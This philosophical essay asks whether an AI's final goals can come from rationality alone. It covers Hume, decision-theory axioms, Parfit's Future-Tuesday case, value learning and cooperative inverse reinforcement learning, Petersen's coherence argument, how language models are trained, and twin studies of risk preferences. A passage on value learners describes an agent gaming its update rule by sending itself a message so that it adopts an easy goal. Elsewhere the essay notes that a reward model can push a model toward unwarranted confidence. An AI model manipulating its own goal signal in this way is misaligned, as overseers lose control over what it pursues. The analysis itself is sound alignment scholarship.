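| Paperclip, theorem, patient | 0.75 | 0.5 | Theorem |

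All six machines are coherent. If we lower the middle utility from 0.75 to 0.25, the first machine will take the coin flip instead and still be coherent. So the axioms don't select a ranking, and once a machine has a ranking, they don't determine which gambles it should accept.

The same is true in general, because the axioms don't mention patients or paperclips. If a set of preferences satisfies them, it will still satisfy them after we swap "patient" and "paperclip" throughout. With ten outcomes, there are about 35 trillion patterns of strict preference between pairs. Transitivity rules out nearly all of them but still leaves 3,628,800 rankings. Only total indifference stays the same however we swap the outcomes, so if purely formal standards did pick out a single set of preferences as rational, it would have to be that one.

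Decision theorists accept that their theory does not supply an agent's ends. The philosopher Johanna Thoma writes that expected utility theory does not prescribe specific ends and rules out only certain combinations of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls decision theory a minimal account of rationality, which sets aside the question of which desires are appropriate.

An example from Suppes (1956), in *The Role of Subjective Probability and Utility in Decision-Making*, can be used to show what total indifference would be like in practice. A bread distributor has to order loaves the evening before he sells them, and grocers buy fewer when it rains. He makes the following profits:

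| | Order 700 loaves | Order 800 loaves | Order 900 loaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | $21.00 | $19.00 | $17.00 |
| No rain | $21.00 | $24.00 | $26.50 |

If the chance of rain is 50%, the three possible orders have expected profits of $21.00, $21.50 and $21.75, so a distributor who wants to maximize his average profit should order 900 loaves. One who cared only about not wasting bread would order 700, the most he can sell on a rainy day. A totally indifferent distributor could make the same calculations from the same forecast, but he would give every result the same utility, so his three options would tie whatever the weather. He would violate no axiom and have no reason to choose one order over another. A machine in his position might still place an order if it had a tie-breaking rule, such as taking the first option on the list, but that rule would then determine its choice.

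Suppes classifies Savage's axiom against total indifference as a structure axiom, which limits the situations a theory covers, rather than a rationality axiom. His own theory has a structure axiom that requires infinitely many possible decisions, and he is reluctant to call the distributor irrational for having fewer. But indifference, unlike the number of options, is a fact about the distributor's attitudes rather than his situation. Someone could therefore insist that a rational agent has to care about something, though any preference at all would satisfy Savage's axiom.

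### An agent that wants only the truth

The question left open in 2013 was how an AI would behave if it had no goal except rationality. Because the standards of rationality also cover belief, part of that question is what an agent would do if its only final goal were to believe truths.

The agent first has to know which truths to seek. If all truths count equally, it should collect the ones that are easiest to find. Digits of pi are easy to compute and never run out, so it might end up behaving much like Bostrom's pi calculator. Suppose it instead values information, measured in bits, the standard unit for how much uncertainty an answer removes. A fair coin toss provides one bit, and the answer to a yes-or-no question provides at most one, even if the question is whether a drug cures malaria. An agent that valued bits might therefore spend its time tossing coins and writing down the results.

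The suggestion that the agent should look for *important* truths assumes a desire it may not have. The truth about the drug is important to us because we don't want people to die of malaria, and this agent has no such desire. "Important" might instead mean that a truth explains many other truths. Those are good truths to want, but an agent can believe exactly what its evidence supports without wanting them.

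The agent also needs a view of how bad false beliefs are compared with how good true ones are. Suppose that a true belief is worth 1, a false belief is worth −k, and no belief is worth 0. If a claim has probability p, the expected value of believing it is p − k(1 − p), which is positive exactly when p is greater than k/(1 + k). With k = 1, the agent should believe anything more likely than not. With k = 9, it should believe only what is more than 90% likely. The agent can use evidence to work out p, but not to work out what k should be.

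Finally, the agent has to weigh one inquiry against another. Suppose it can use a year of computing time either to measure 10,000 grains of sand or to attempt a physics problem that it has a 50% chance of solving. If each measurement is worth 1 and the solution is worth w, it should choose physics only if w is greater than 20,000. The norms of evidence are compatible with any value of w. They also set no limit on what the agent should sacrifice for knowledge. If its computer needs a hospital's electricity, the agent will count cutting off the hospital as a drawback only if it expects to learn less as a result.

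Hume's merchant avoids these problems because he does his sums to pay his debts. A purely epistemic agent has no other wants to direct its inquiries, so it also needs k, w and some account of which truths count. A defender could say that any values would do and that the agent might choose them at random. The agent would then have a definite goal, but that goal would come from the random choice and not from its rationality.

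### A coherent preference that still seems irrational

Rationalists about ends reply that rationality requires more than consistency. Their best-known example comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), which Bostrom quotes. A man cares equally about the quality of his experiences in every part of his future, except that he never cares about pain or pleasure on a future Tuesday. He would always choose great suffering on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. When Tuesday arrives, he minds pain as much as anyone. Parfit thought this Future-Tuesday Indifference irrational, even though it needn't involve any false belief and the man's preferences at any one time can satisfy all the axioms.

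The man's preferences change, which complicates the example. Suppose he needs an operation that will cause 10 units of pain on Tuesday or 1 unit on Wednesday. On Monday, he counts the Tuesday pain as 0 and the Wednesday pain as 1, so he chooses Tuesday. On Tuesday, he counts them as 10 and 1 and tries to escape. A Humean could say that he seems irrational because he keeps undoing his own plans.

In his blog post *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), Richard Chappell reports and answers the philosopher Sharon Street's defence of the indifferent man. To remove the conflict, Street imagines a man, Indy, who remains indifferent during Tuesday itself. She argues that he isn't so obviously irrational once we picture him in detail. If he feels the pain but doesn't mind it, like a monk who calmly endures hot coals, perhaps he doesn't suffer in the ordinary way.

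Chappell replies that Indy is no longer a case of caring about Tuesdays as such. If Indy were locked in a dungeon with no calendar, he could notice that pain had stopped bothering him and infer that it was Tuesday. His preference may track this change in his experience, and it is perfectly sensible to schedule pain for a day when it won't make you suffer. To test the preference itself, Chappell imagines a man whose psychology is the same every day and offers him two options:

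1. On Tuesday, a machine gives him the full experience of intense suffering, if necessary after brainwashing him to think that it is Wednesday.
2. On Wednesday, the machine gives him moderate suffering.

Someone with genuine Future-Tuesday Indifference chooses the first option, but if Indy does so, he no longer seems reasonable. If he chooses the second, he does care about suffering on Tuesdays.

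Chappell's version makes a good case that a stable, consistent preference can still be irrational in the ordinary sense. It relies on intuition, as he acknowledges, and a committed Humean can call the preference bizarre without calling it irrational. Bostrom takes no position on whether Parfit is right, because the man in Parfit's example could still be excellent at prediction and planning.

A Humean could even grant that the preference is irrational without granting that reason supplies ends. The man's mistake seems to be that he cares about his suffering but makes an exception for no good reason. Someone who was indifferent to his own suffering every day would make no such exception. To show that this person was also irrational, the rationalist has to claim that suffering gives anyone who would undergo it a reason to avoid it. That is a claim about ends, but it would give no goal to a machine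 that couldn't suffer.

John Broome makes a related objection in *Can a Humean be moderate?* (2009), which distinguishes extreme Humeans, who think that no preferences are irrational, from moderate ones, who think that no single preference is irrational but some patterns of preference are. Anyone who accepts the axioms as requirements of reason and places no limits on ends is a moderate. Broome argues that the moderate position collapses into the extreme one because describing the options more fully can remove any cycle, as it did for the car buyer. Transitivity therefore rules out no preferences unless reason limits which differences an agent may care about.

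*Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* (2017) replies that standard decision theory assumes that the description of a decision already includes everything relevant to the agent, and takes no position on whether that description is legitimate. On this view, the agent's own concerns can set the limit. But even if Broome is right that reason has to set it, a rule that certain differences don't matter can only require indifference between some outcomes, so an agent that is indifferent between all outcomes satisfies every such rule.

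### Reasoning about ends

Other critics object that decision theory leaves out most of the reasoning people do about what to want. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, call expected utility theory a theory of instrumental rationality, not value rationality. They hold that human preferences derive from values and reasons. Expected utility theory gives no guidance on questions such as how to value human and animal lives, when a democracy may give up equality for efficiency, or whether to follow the theory itself.

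One proposal is for AI systems to reason about values with formal methods such as argumentation frameworks, which take a list of which arguments attack which and compute which ones are acceptable. Suppose one argument supports building a dam because it will provide power, and another opposes it because it will flood a village. Each attacks the other, so either position is defensible. If we add that the villagers have already moved away, this attacks the second argument, and only the first remains acceptable. The reasoning has changed what we should want, but it started from the assumptions that power is good and that flooding people's homes is bad.

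Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest starting from judgments that people provide, and they note that one set of judgments may support several defensible conclusions. This makes a strong case that expected utility theory is incomplete. But a Humean can accept that people reason from some values to others, as long as the first values don't come from reasoning alone. Without any value judgments to start from, a framework of this kind would give a machine nothing to pursue.

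In *Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI*, Wright and Sparks (2023) make the bolder claim that AI agents should reason about what their ends should be as well as how to achieve them. Stuart Russell has proposed building machines that try to find out what people want while remaining uncertain about it. Wright and Sparks consider this better than giving machines fixed objectives, but they think machines should also be able to tell when what people want isn't good. In their view, a machine that pursues pointless ends efficiently isn't really intelligent.

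Part of this disagreement is about what "intelligence" means. Bostrom defines it so that the sand-counter can have it, while Wright and Sparks use the word to mean something more. Both sides can agree that someone could build the sand-counter. Wright and Sparks' recommendation assumes that designers have a choice, since nobody would need to design a machine that responds to good reasons for adopting ends if every capable machine already did.

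If some things are worth pursuing whatever an agent happens to want, and a designer could build an AI that recognised and pursued them, the AI could get its ends from reason and the designer wouldn't have to choose them. Humeans deny that there are reasons of this kind, which don't depend on what the agent wants, and designers would have to find out how to make a machine respond to them. The machine would also have to do much more than be consistent, respect evidence and take the means to its ends.

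Even if Hume was right that ends don't come from reason, it doesn't follow that someone has to write preferences into an AI. Hume thought that nature had implanted some of our ends as instincts, and other processes might produce ends in a machine. The philosopher Steve Petersen, for instance, has argued that a machine could learn its final goals.

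## How a machine can acquire preferences nobody specified

Petersen himself raises a difficulty for his claim. *Machines learning values* (Petersen, 2020) describes how the chess program AlphaZero learned, by playing against itself, to value its queen more than its knights. It could learn this because it already had the goal of winning, and keeping the queen usually helped. AlphaZero will sacrifice its queen if doing so wins the game.

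A machine learning a final goal (a terminal preference) seems to have nothing comparable to learn from. If it revises the goal because the goal falls short of some further standard, then meeting that standard was its real final goal. If it revises the goal for no reason, it hasn't learned anything. Petersen calls this Hume's dilemma in an earlier paper, *Superintelligence as superethical* (2016).

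The third premise of the argument about self-sufficient AI is that an AI can learn whatever it comes to want beyond the standards of rationality. Several designs let a machine acquire wants despite the dilemma, and they differ in what the designer must supply.

### Motives without rewards

A machine might acquire goals without measuring them against anything. In *Architecture-Based Motivation vs Reward-Based Motivation* (2009), the philosopher and AI researcher Aaron Sloman argued that the way an agent is built can be enough to give it motives. He rejected the common assumption that an agent adopts a new goal only because it expects some reward from achieving it.

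A motive generator works like the knee-jerk reflex, except that it produces a goal instead of a movement. When it detects its triggering condition, it adds a goal to the agent's current goals, and the agent plans for that goal as it would for any other. The agent needn't expect any benefit from the goal or know why it has it. Evolution may have preserved a generator because animals that had it survived more often, but nothing in the animal has to represent that advantage.

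A kitten that chases leaves could work this way. When a leaf blows past, a generator responds to the small moving object and gives the kitten the goal of catching it. The kitten then works out how to stalk the leaf and when to pounce. This is good practice for hunting mice, but the kitten's goal is to catch the leaf, not to practise.

If the kitten chased leaves for the sake of a pleasant feeling, a pill that produced the same feeling would do just as well, but the pill is no help if the kitten's goal is to catch the leaf. An observer could still describe the kitten as maximising a utility function that gives caught leaves a high score. As with the representation theorem, though, this would show only that the kitten acts as if it were maximising something.

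Sloman's proposal removes one objection to the third premise, that an agent can't acquire wants unless it starts with a signal that marks some experiences as better than others. The generator is still built in, and it consists of a condition and a pattern for the goals it produces. The kitten's generator is close to a built-in preference for catching small moving things. Other generators would leave the agent's goals much more open. A robot whose generator gave it whatever goals it saw people around it pursuing would take up baking in a bakery and chess in a chess club, even if its designer had never heard of either.

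This robot's goals have causes, but it has no reason for adopting them. It can't be mistaken in taking up chess. If it sees one person building a wall and another knocking it down, the generator gives it both goals and no way to choose between them.

### Learning what someone else wants

In value learning, the designer gives the machine a final goal that never changes, but the machine has to find out what that goal requires. Everitt and Hutter's *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) contrasts this with the standard utility-maximising agent, whose designer has to write the utility function by hand. A value learner tries to maximise a true utility function that it doesn't yet know.

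Daniel Dewey proposed an agent of this kind in 2011. It considers many possible utility functions and gives each a weight that depends on what it has observed. It then chooses the action a with the highest value of

Σₕ P(h | a) · Σᵤ P(U | h) · U(h)

Here h is a possible history of everything the agent does and observes, P(h | a) is the probability of that history if the agent takes action a, and P(U | h) is the weight the agent would give to utility function U after that history.

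Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring what someone wants from what they do. A robot that simply adopted the wants it inferred would watch people get coffee in the morning and end up wanting coffee itself. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) instead models value learning as a game between a human and a robot. The robot's fixed objective is to maximise the human's reward, but only the human knows her reward function.

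In one example, a robot helps a woman make office supplies. A number θ between 0 and 1 represents how much she cares about paperclips relative to staples, so p paperclips and q staples are worth θp + (1 − θ)q to her. The robot can make 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

In a simplified version of the example, she prefers either paperclips (θ = 0.8) or staples (θ = 0.2), and the robot initially considers these two hypotheses equally likely. It watches her make a few batches before it acts, and assumes that 90% of the time she makes the item she prefers.

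| Batches the robot has seen | Probability that she prefers paperclips | Expected value of 90 paperclips | Expected value of 50 of each | Expected value of 90 staples | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 45 | 50 | 45 | 50 of each |
| Paperclips | 90% | 66.6 | 50 | 23.4 | 90 paperclips |
| Paperclips, staples | 50% | 45 | 50 | 45 | 50 of each |
| Paperclips, staples, staples | 10% | 23.4 | 50 | 66.6 | 90 staples |

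The robot's objective throughout was to maximise θp + (1 − θ)q for whatever θ the woman actually has, although someone who saw only what it was ready to make would think that its goal kept changing. Bostrom illustrates the same point with an AI whose goal is to fulfil the values described in a sealed envelope. As he puts it, "Learning does not change the goal", only the AI's beliefs about it.

The fixed objective also gives the robot a reason to learn. Unlike the agent that wanted only the truth, which had no way to decide which truths to seek, this robot needs to know θ. The woman also has a reason to teach it. Suppose that θ could be anything from 0 to 1 with equal probability, and that hers is 0.52. If she were working alone, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04 to her, instead of one of each, worth 1. A robot that assumed she was choosing as she would alone would conclude that θ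 was above 0.5, and 0.75 on average, so it would make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8 to her. If she makes one of each, the robot will infer that she has no preference and make 50 of each, worth 50. She gives up 0.04 to gain 3.2, so she teaches and the robot learns without anyone having to program either of them to value teaching or learning.

Value learning still leaves a good deal built in. The robot has a terminal preference for satisfying the woman's preferences, and it prefers paperclips or staples only as a means to this. Its set of hypotheses about what she wants is also fixed, so if she would rather have a clear desk than either product, it can never find out.

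The robot also needs a model of how her behaviour reflects her wants. If its designer had got the model backwards, so that it expected her to make the item she *didn't* want in 90% of cases, the first batch of paperclips would have led it to make 90 staples. The original game assumed that the human acts rationally. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) shows how to solve the game with a weaker assumption. But the robot still needs some model, because without one a pile of paperclips would be no evidence of what anyone wanted.

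Finally, the game assumes that θ never changes. Suppose the woman makes ten batches of paperclips, changes her mind, and makes five batches of staples. In the two-hypothesis version, each batch multiplies or divides the odds by 9, so the robot will still put the odds that she prefers paperclips at 9⁵, or 59,049, to 1.

*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) argues that a value learner has to represent why we value an outcome, not just that we do. A robot that knows only that someone likes coffee may bring her a cup at midnight, but it won't if it knows she drinks coffee to stay awake at work. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides the problem into two tasks. The machine first learns what each value, such as safety or speed, means in practice, and then learns from a person's choices how that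 person weighs them. Someone who counts safety twice as much as speed would score a route as 2x + y, where x is how safe it is and y is how fast. The machine learns the 2, but it is given the list of values at the start.

The rule for updating on evidence is also built in, and a bad rule could let the machine choose its own goals. *value learners and wireheading*, a LessWrong discussion, explains that Dewey's agent scores each possible future using the weights it would give its possible goals if that future came about. For example, a drone might not know whether its customer wants a parcel taken to the depot next door, which is easy, or to her house, which it reaches only half the time. If its rule treats any message as evidence, it can send itself the message "depot" and be almost certain of success by its new standard. Petersen calls this kind of changing what one wants to fit the facts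 "thinkful wishing".

A rule that accounted for who sent the message would remove the incentive. In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) established when some kinds of agent face this problem and described an "indifferent" agent that avoids it. So a machine can learn its values honestly, but value learning alone doesn't guarantee that it will.

### Petersen's route from coherence to ethics

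A value learner looks to somebody else to find out what its goal requires, but people seem able to work out better final goals for themselves. Petersen's example is Ebenezer Scrooge, the miser in Dickens's *A Christmas Carol*, who stops hoarding money and starts spreading good cheer. A Humean can reply that Scrooge always wanted to be happy and has learned a better way to achieve that. But "be happy" is so vague that working out what it requires is hard to distinguish from choosing a new goal.

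*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) offers some mathematical support for taking this kind of reflection seriously. Standard theorems guarantee that learning about the world never has negative expected value, and the paper gives a parallel guarantee for learning about one's own values. It recommends that agents treat their utility functions as provisional hypotheses. But it measures improvement by how well an agent's choices realise its underlying values, so it assumes that the agent already has values for those hypotheses to be about.

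Petersen tries to avoid assuming a prior goal by making overall coherence the standard. A machine seeking coherence can revise any of its goals, plans and beliefs, and it adjusts them until they support one another as well as possible. He compares this to seating wedding guests, where the planner scores how well each pair gets on and looks for the arrangement with the highest total. In 2016 he described coherence as substantive enough to guide reasoning but too formal to count as a goal.

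He used this idea to argue that a superintelligence might become ethical without anyone making it so:

1. Even simple-sounding goals are too complex to write into a machine in full. A machine told to maximise paperclips needs to know whether staples count, and whether a paperclip counts if it is 20 nanometres long or if no paper is left for it to clip.
2. The machine therefore has to learn what its goal is, and it does this by looking for coherence.
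3. Coherence extends over time. Parfit's man with Future-Tuesday Indifference keeps undoing his own plans. To be coherent, an agent has to treat its future self as a partner.
4. Software can copy and modify itself, so there is no sharp line between a machine's future self and a separate descendant that shares its goals.
5. The same connection runs backwards. The machine's designers gave it its goal, so it has to take their intentions into account, and there is no sharp line between the designers' goals and everyone else's.
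6. The machine will therefore form its own goal by making everyone's goals cohere, and reasoning in this way plausibly just is ethical reasoning.

The first two steps are persuasive for most goals people would want to give a machine. The fifth is weaker. People know that natural selection shaped their desires in ways that led to reproduction, and they use contraception without being incoherent. A machine could likewise know exactly why its designers wanted paperclips and regard this as a fact about its history. Petersen can reply that the machine's goal is vague, unlike a settled desire, and that the designers' intentions are an obvious way to make it precise. But the machine could also settle on the simplest definition, and coherence alone doesn't favour the one its designers intended.

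The lack of a sharp line doesn't justify Petersen's last step either. Day and night differ even though no sharp line separates them. A machine could give its own goals a weight of 1, a close copy's goals 0.9, its designer's goals 0.5 and a stranger's 0.01, and apply these weights consistently.

Even a machine that gave everyone equal weight might not behave ethically. If nine people want to enslave a tenth, who wants to stay free, and each satisfied wish scores one point, enslaving him wins by nine to one. To get a better answer, the machine has to count the wish for freedom more heavily or refuse to count the wish to dominate. Those are ethical judgments, and it can't derive them from the instruction to make the wishes fit together. Petersen acknowledges a related objection from the philosopher Allan Gibbard, that a Caligula who wanted to maximise suffering could be thoroughly coherent.

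Petersen also recognises that the argument fails if a machine can have a goal simple enough to write down in full, such as making as many objects as possible from a certain alloy, in a certain shape and size. He put the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30%.

In his 2020 paper, Petersen gives the designer much more to do. He also accepts, as he had not in the earlier paper, that maximal coherence could be called the fixed final goal of a machine that learns its values. But he adds that no agent could seek "pure" coherence; the machine has to start with other goals that it can make coherent. He therefore proposes giving it many simple values that it will blend into a complex one. To get a machine to care about human happiness, for example, designers might reward it for smiles, laughter, reports of being happy, freedom from coercion and much else. No single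 signal would be a good guide, but the machine might discover that something underlies most of them.

How the values blend depends on the constraints that relate them to one another. Petersen illustrates this with the decision theorist Howard Raiffa, who had to choose between a job at Harvard and his post at Columbia. In Petersen's invented numbers, Harvard scores 7 for research, 8 for comfort and 4 for culture, and Columbia scores 5, 6 and 9. With weights of 5, 3 and 2, Harvard has the higher weighted average, 6.7 to 6.1. With weights of 3, 3 and 4, Columbia leads by 6.9 to 6.1, even though the simple values are the same. A designer who wanted a machine to care about happiness would have to find a mixture that worked, and Petersen warns that a designer who fails with a superintelligence is unlikely to get another attempt.

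### Rationality as a learned norm

Sloman, Dewey and Petersen all assume that the machine can reason, and ask where its goals come from. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, propose that people learn their standards of rationality the same way they learn their other customs. In their model, a person's brain contains something like a language model, which predicts how a sequence of words or other symbols will continue.

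In their example, Alice sees an apple and a banana on a table. Her memory supplies "Alice is hungry" and "Alice likes to eat apples". The network predicts what Alice will do next without comparing the utility of the two fruits, and the prediction becomes her action, so she eats the apple. If her memory had also supplied a request from her friend Bob to save him the apple, the most likely continuation would have been that she eats the banana.

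More complicated decisions involve a series of questions, and the answer to each becomes part of the context for the next. The rational agent in economics textbooks asks what its options are, what would follow from each, and which has the highest expected value. Leibo and colleagues think that people more often ask what kind of situation they are in, what kind of person they are, and what such a person does in such a situation. People learn both series of questions and when each is appropriate. Economists use the first partly because a journal will reject a paper that violates the axioms of expected utility theory.

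In the original argument, the standards of rationality come first and the agent learns everything else. On the new theory, a person learns those standards by absorbing a culture, and she acquires her preferences the same way. When she thinks "I am the kind of person who likes rock music", she is completing a pattern in her past experience. If she later takes up electronic music, the pattern has changed. Leibo and colleagues object that inverse reinforcement learning can't easily explain such a change, because it assumes a fixed reward function, as the office-supplies robot did.

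One argument for the theory is that people reason differently in different settings. In laboratory puzzles with unfamiliar material, people often fail to infer that p is false from "if p, then q" and "not q", but they make the same inference easily in an argument. We would expect this if inference were a custom tied to particular situations, but also if people had a general ability to reason that worked less well on unfamiliar material. We therefore can't use this evidence to choose between the two explanations.

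The theory fits well with the lesson of Carroll's regress. A network that has learned to follow "if it's raining, the ground is wet" and "it's raining" with "the ground is wet" has the habit of inference that the Tortoise lacked, and nobody wrote the rule into it. But it could have learned an invalid rule just as thoroughly from different examples.

But it is hard to see how *all* the standards of rationality could come from a community. To learn a community's customs, a network must already be able to change its predictions in response to what it observes. If the people around it always queue, it has to become more confident that they will queue. That is a simple form of believing on evidence. The original argument is therefore partly right that some rational standards come first, although the network follows this standard without having a preference for it.

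Leibo and colleagues claim that their theory is simpler than its rivals because it needs only pattern completion, whereas rational-choice theories need both a mechanism for maximising utility and a utility function. This advantage shrinks if we count what the network has to contain, because the information that a utility function would have supplied is now in Alice's memories and in the culture that trained her. Her hunger doesn't seem to come from her culture. The theory also starts with an adult who already knows her culture, and explains less about how a child learns it. The parts that remain built in are a network that learns to predict, a memory and a way of retrieving relevant memories, none of which is a preference for one outcome over another.

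### How training gives language models their dispositions

Language models acquire their dispositions in stages. In pretraining, a network with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, processes an enormous amount of text and predicts each next word or part of a word. Its score for each prediction is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to what came next. A probability of 10% scores 2.30, and a probability of 50% scores 0.69. Training adjusts the weights to lower the score.

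If shopkeepers in the training text are usually polite to customers, a model that predicts what shopkeepers say will produce polite replies when it takes that role, even though nobody told it to. Leibo and colleagues point out that a model trained only on material from 1950 would absorb very different norms about gender and authority from one trained on material from 2025. Pretraining gives a model many such tendencies, and the context determines which of them it displays. If the text so far states that the goal is to maximise quarterly profits, the model will continue with the sort of action businesspeople recommend.

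Preference training makes some of these tendencies much stronger than others. In a common version, people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to give each answer a number r such that

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If people choose A three times out of four, the best fit is for r(A) to exceed r(B) by ln 3, or about 1.1. The developers then adjust the language model's weights so that it produces answers with higher scores. Changing the weights usually has a more lasting effect than putting an instruction in the prompt. Leibo and colleagues compare the two to a person's ingrained habits and a rule she has to keep in mind.

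The people who compare the answers see only a tiny fraction of the situations the model will encounter, so its behaviour elsewhere depends on what the two networks generalise from their choices. If people slightly favour confident answers because they are easier to read, the reward model may learn to score confidence highly. The language model may then give confident answers even on subjects where its answers are unreliable, although no one asked for this and most of those involved would have objected. Developers also write down some of what they want, in guidelines for the people who compare answers or in principles for the model, but these too affect the model through what it generalises from them.

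If a preference is a disposition to rank options and choose accordingly, a trained model can have preferences that nobody wrote down. Experiments can test whether those preferences are consistent. It is less clear whether they are built in, because that depends on when the agent's experience begins. If training counts as experience, the model started with random weights and learned nearly everything it is disposed to do. If the agent exists only after training, it has all these preferences before its first conversation, and its designers fixed them without knowing what they all were.

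## How far human preferences are learned

Infants can taste for months before they are born, so it is as hard to say when experience begins for them as for a language model. This matters because much of the appeal of the argument's third premise, that an AI can learn whatever else it comes to want, comes from comparing AIs with people. People clearly learn some of their wants, since nobody is born wanting a pension or a piano. But the comparison supports the idea of an AI with no built-in preferences only if people could have learned those wants without already having others.

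### Tastes at birth

In *Neonatal facial expressions in response to different qualities and intensities* (1983), researchers gave 23 newborns water, sugar solutions and two bitter substances, urea and quinine. Coders studied videotapes of the infants' faces without knowing which liquid each had tasted. Some expressions appeared with every liquid, but others were associated with a particular taste and were more common with stronger solutions.

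A grimace might be only a reflex, so how much infants drink is better evidence of a preference. *First Bites*, a review of infant feeding, describes a study at the Pennsylvania Hospital in which newborns had five minutes to drink water or a sugar solution. They drank nearly three times as much sugar solution as water.

Newborns seem to prefer sweet liquids to plain water, if a preference is a disposition to rank and choose. It is less certain that they have this preference before any experience. Fetuses already swallow more often when the fluid around them is sweetened and less often when it is bitter, but by then they have been swallowing it for some time.

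The psychologist Daniel Lehrman warned in the 1950s against calling behaviour innate just because it is present at birth. The AI researcher Alex Turner cites Lehrman's example of newly hatched chicks in *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022). Konrad Lorenz thought chicks peck by instinct, but another researcher, Kuo, traced the pecking to movements the chick makes inside the egg.

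Taste preferences are more likely to come from evolution than from learning. *Are There Sensitive Periods for Food Acceptance in Infancy?* points out that sweet foods may supply energy and that bitter ones may be poisonous. An infant who had to learn this by trial and error might die from eating something poisonous.

### What twins can and cannot show

Almost all newborns like sugar, but adults differ greatly in how they feel about risk. To find out how far genes account for such differences, researchers compare identical twins, who share all their DNA, with fraternal twins, who share on average half of the genes that vary between people.

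Kettlewell, Tymula and Yoo (2023), in *The Heritability of Economic Preferences*, set out the standard method. It divides the variation in a trait into a part due to genes (A), a part due to the environment that siblings share (C), and a part due to each person's own environment (E). Heritability is the genetic part as a share of the total, A/(A + C + E). If identical twins' environments are no more alike than fraternal twins' in any way that affects the trait, researchers can estimate the shares from two correlations, one for each kind of twin:

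- Genes: 2 × (identical − fraternal)
- Shared environment: 2 × fraternal − identical
- Own environment: 1 − identical

For example, if attitudes to risk correlate at 0.45 between identical twins and 0.30 between fraternal twins, the estimated shares of variation are 30% for genes, 15% for shared environment, and 55% for unshared environment and measurement error.

The table gives results from studies that rewarded the twins according to their choices. The figures for the earlier studies come from the appendix to the published version of *An analysis of heritability in preferences using behavioral models of decision-making*.

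| Twins | Identical / fraternal pairs | Choice | Variation attributed to genes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish adults | 307 / 135 | An even chance of 100 kronor, or a smaller sum for certain | 16% |
| American boys aged 12 | 82 / 71 | How far to inflate a balloon that might burst | 28% |
| American girls aged 12 | 87 / 49 | The same | 17% |
| Chinese twins, average age 30 | 158 / 62 | An even chance of 40 or nothing, 20 for certain, or 15 for certain | 54% |
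| Australian adults | 401 / 159 | A series of risky choices | 36–48% |

The Swedish study, *Genetic Variation in Preferences for Giving and Risk Taking* (Cesarini, Dawes and colleagues, 2009), also measured how much people gave away. It put the genetic share at roughly 20% for both giving and risk taking. The Australian figures are Kettlewell and colleagues' own. Their average for earlier studies of risky choices is 25%, with a 95% confidence interval from 20% to 30%. This average is less reliable than it looks, because a single British study, which asked twins how much of an imaginary £100,000 they would invest, receives 64% of the weight. When Kettlewell and colleagues weighted the studies more evenly, the average rose to 36%.

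Their own estimate is higher partly because they separated real differences in attitude from mistakes. If one twin misreads a question, the pair will look less alike, and the standard method counts the difference as an effect of their separate environments. An earlier paper they cite put noise at about 40% of the variation in experimental measures of risk preference.

Researchers can also look directly for links between DNA and behaviour. A study of more than 900,000 people found 99 places in the genome associated with their answers to a question about willingness to take risks, but estimated heritability at only 5%. Kettlewell and colleagues suspect that the estimate was low because the study used a crude yes-or-no question. The estimate rose to 16% with a measure based on several risky behaviours.

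The results for patience depend even more on the method. In earlier twin studies, the estimated genetic share of the variation averages 38%. Kettlewell and colleagues adjusted for the twins' attitudes to risk and attributed none of the variation to genes and 33% to the environment that siblings share. Without that adjustment, they attributed the family's share to genes instead. People who dislike risk may take money today because money promised for next month might not arrive, so a test of patience can easily measure caution too.

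Even a precise estimate of heritability wouldn't settle whether a preference is learned. Heritability describes differences among the people studied, so it depends on how varied their genes and environments are. If every child had the same upbringing, heritability would rise without any change in anyone's genes. A heritability of 25% for caution therefore doesn't mean that a quarter of someone's caution comes from her genes and the rest from her upbringing.

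Heritability measures how much of the variation between people is due to genetic differences, so a built-in preference can have a heritability of zero. If everyone inherited an equally strong liking for sugar, any differences in how much people liked it would come from experience. A learned preference can also be highly heritable. Suppose some children inherit good balance, enjoy climbing because they rarely fall, and grow into adults who like taking risks. Identical twins would tend to have similar balance and so learn similar attitudes to risk. The twin studies are therefore evidence that genes influence people's attitudes to risk, but they don't show that anyone has such an attitude before having relevant experience.

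### Flavours, familiarity and culture

Experiments that control infants' exposure provide better evidence about learning. Mennella, Jagnow and Beauchamp (2001), in *Prenatal and postnatal flavor learning by human infants*, randomly assigned 46 pregnant women to three groups. One group drank carrot juice late in pregnancy and water while breastfeeding, another did the reverse, and a control group drank water in both periods. The women assigned juice drank 300 ml four days a week.

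When the infants were nearly six months old and had never eaten carrots, their mothers fed them cereal made with water on one day and with carrot juice on another. Infants who had tasted the flavour before birth or through breast milk made fewer negative faces at the carrot cereal than at the plain cereal, while the control infants showed no such difference. Mothers who had drunk the juice during pregnancy also thought their infants enjoyed the carrot cereal more. The infants tended to eat more of it too, but this difference wasn't statistically significant.

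The effect on the infants' faces may be small. In *Chemosensory continuity from prenatal to postnatal life in humans*, Ustun, Covey and Reissland (2023) measured it with Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread within them. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one. Comparing the infants exposed before birth with the controls, they calculated d = −0.15, with a standard error of 0.39, so the data are compatible with no effect.

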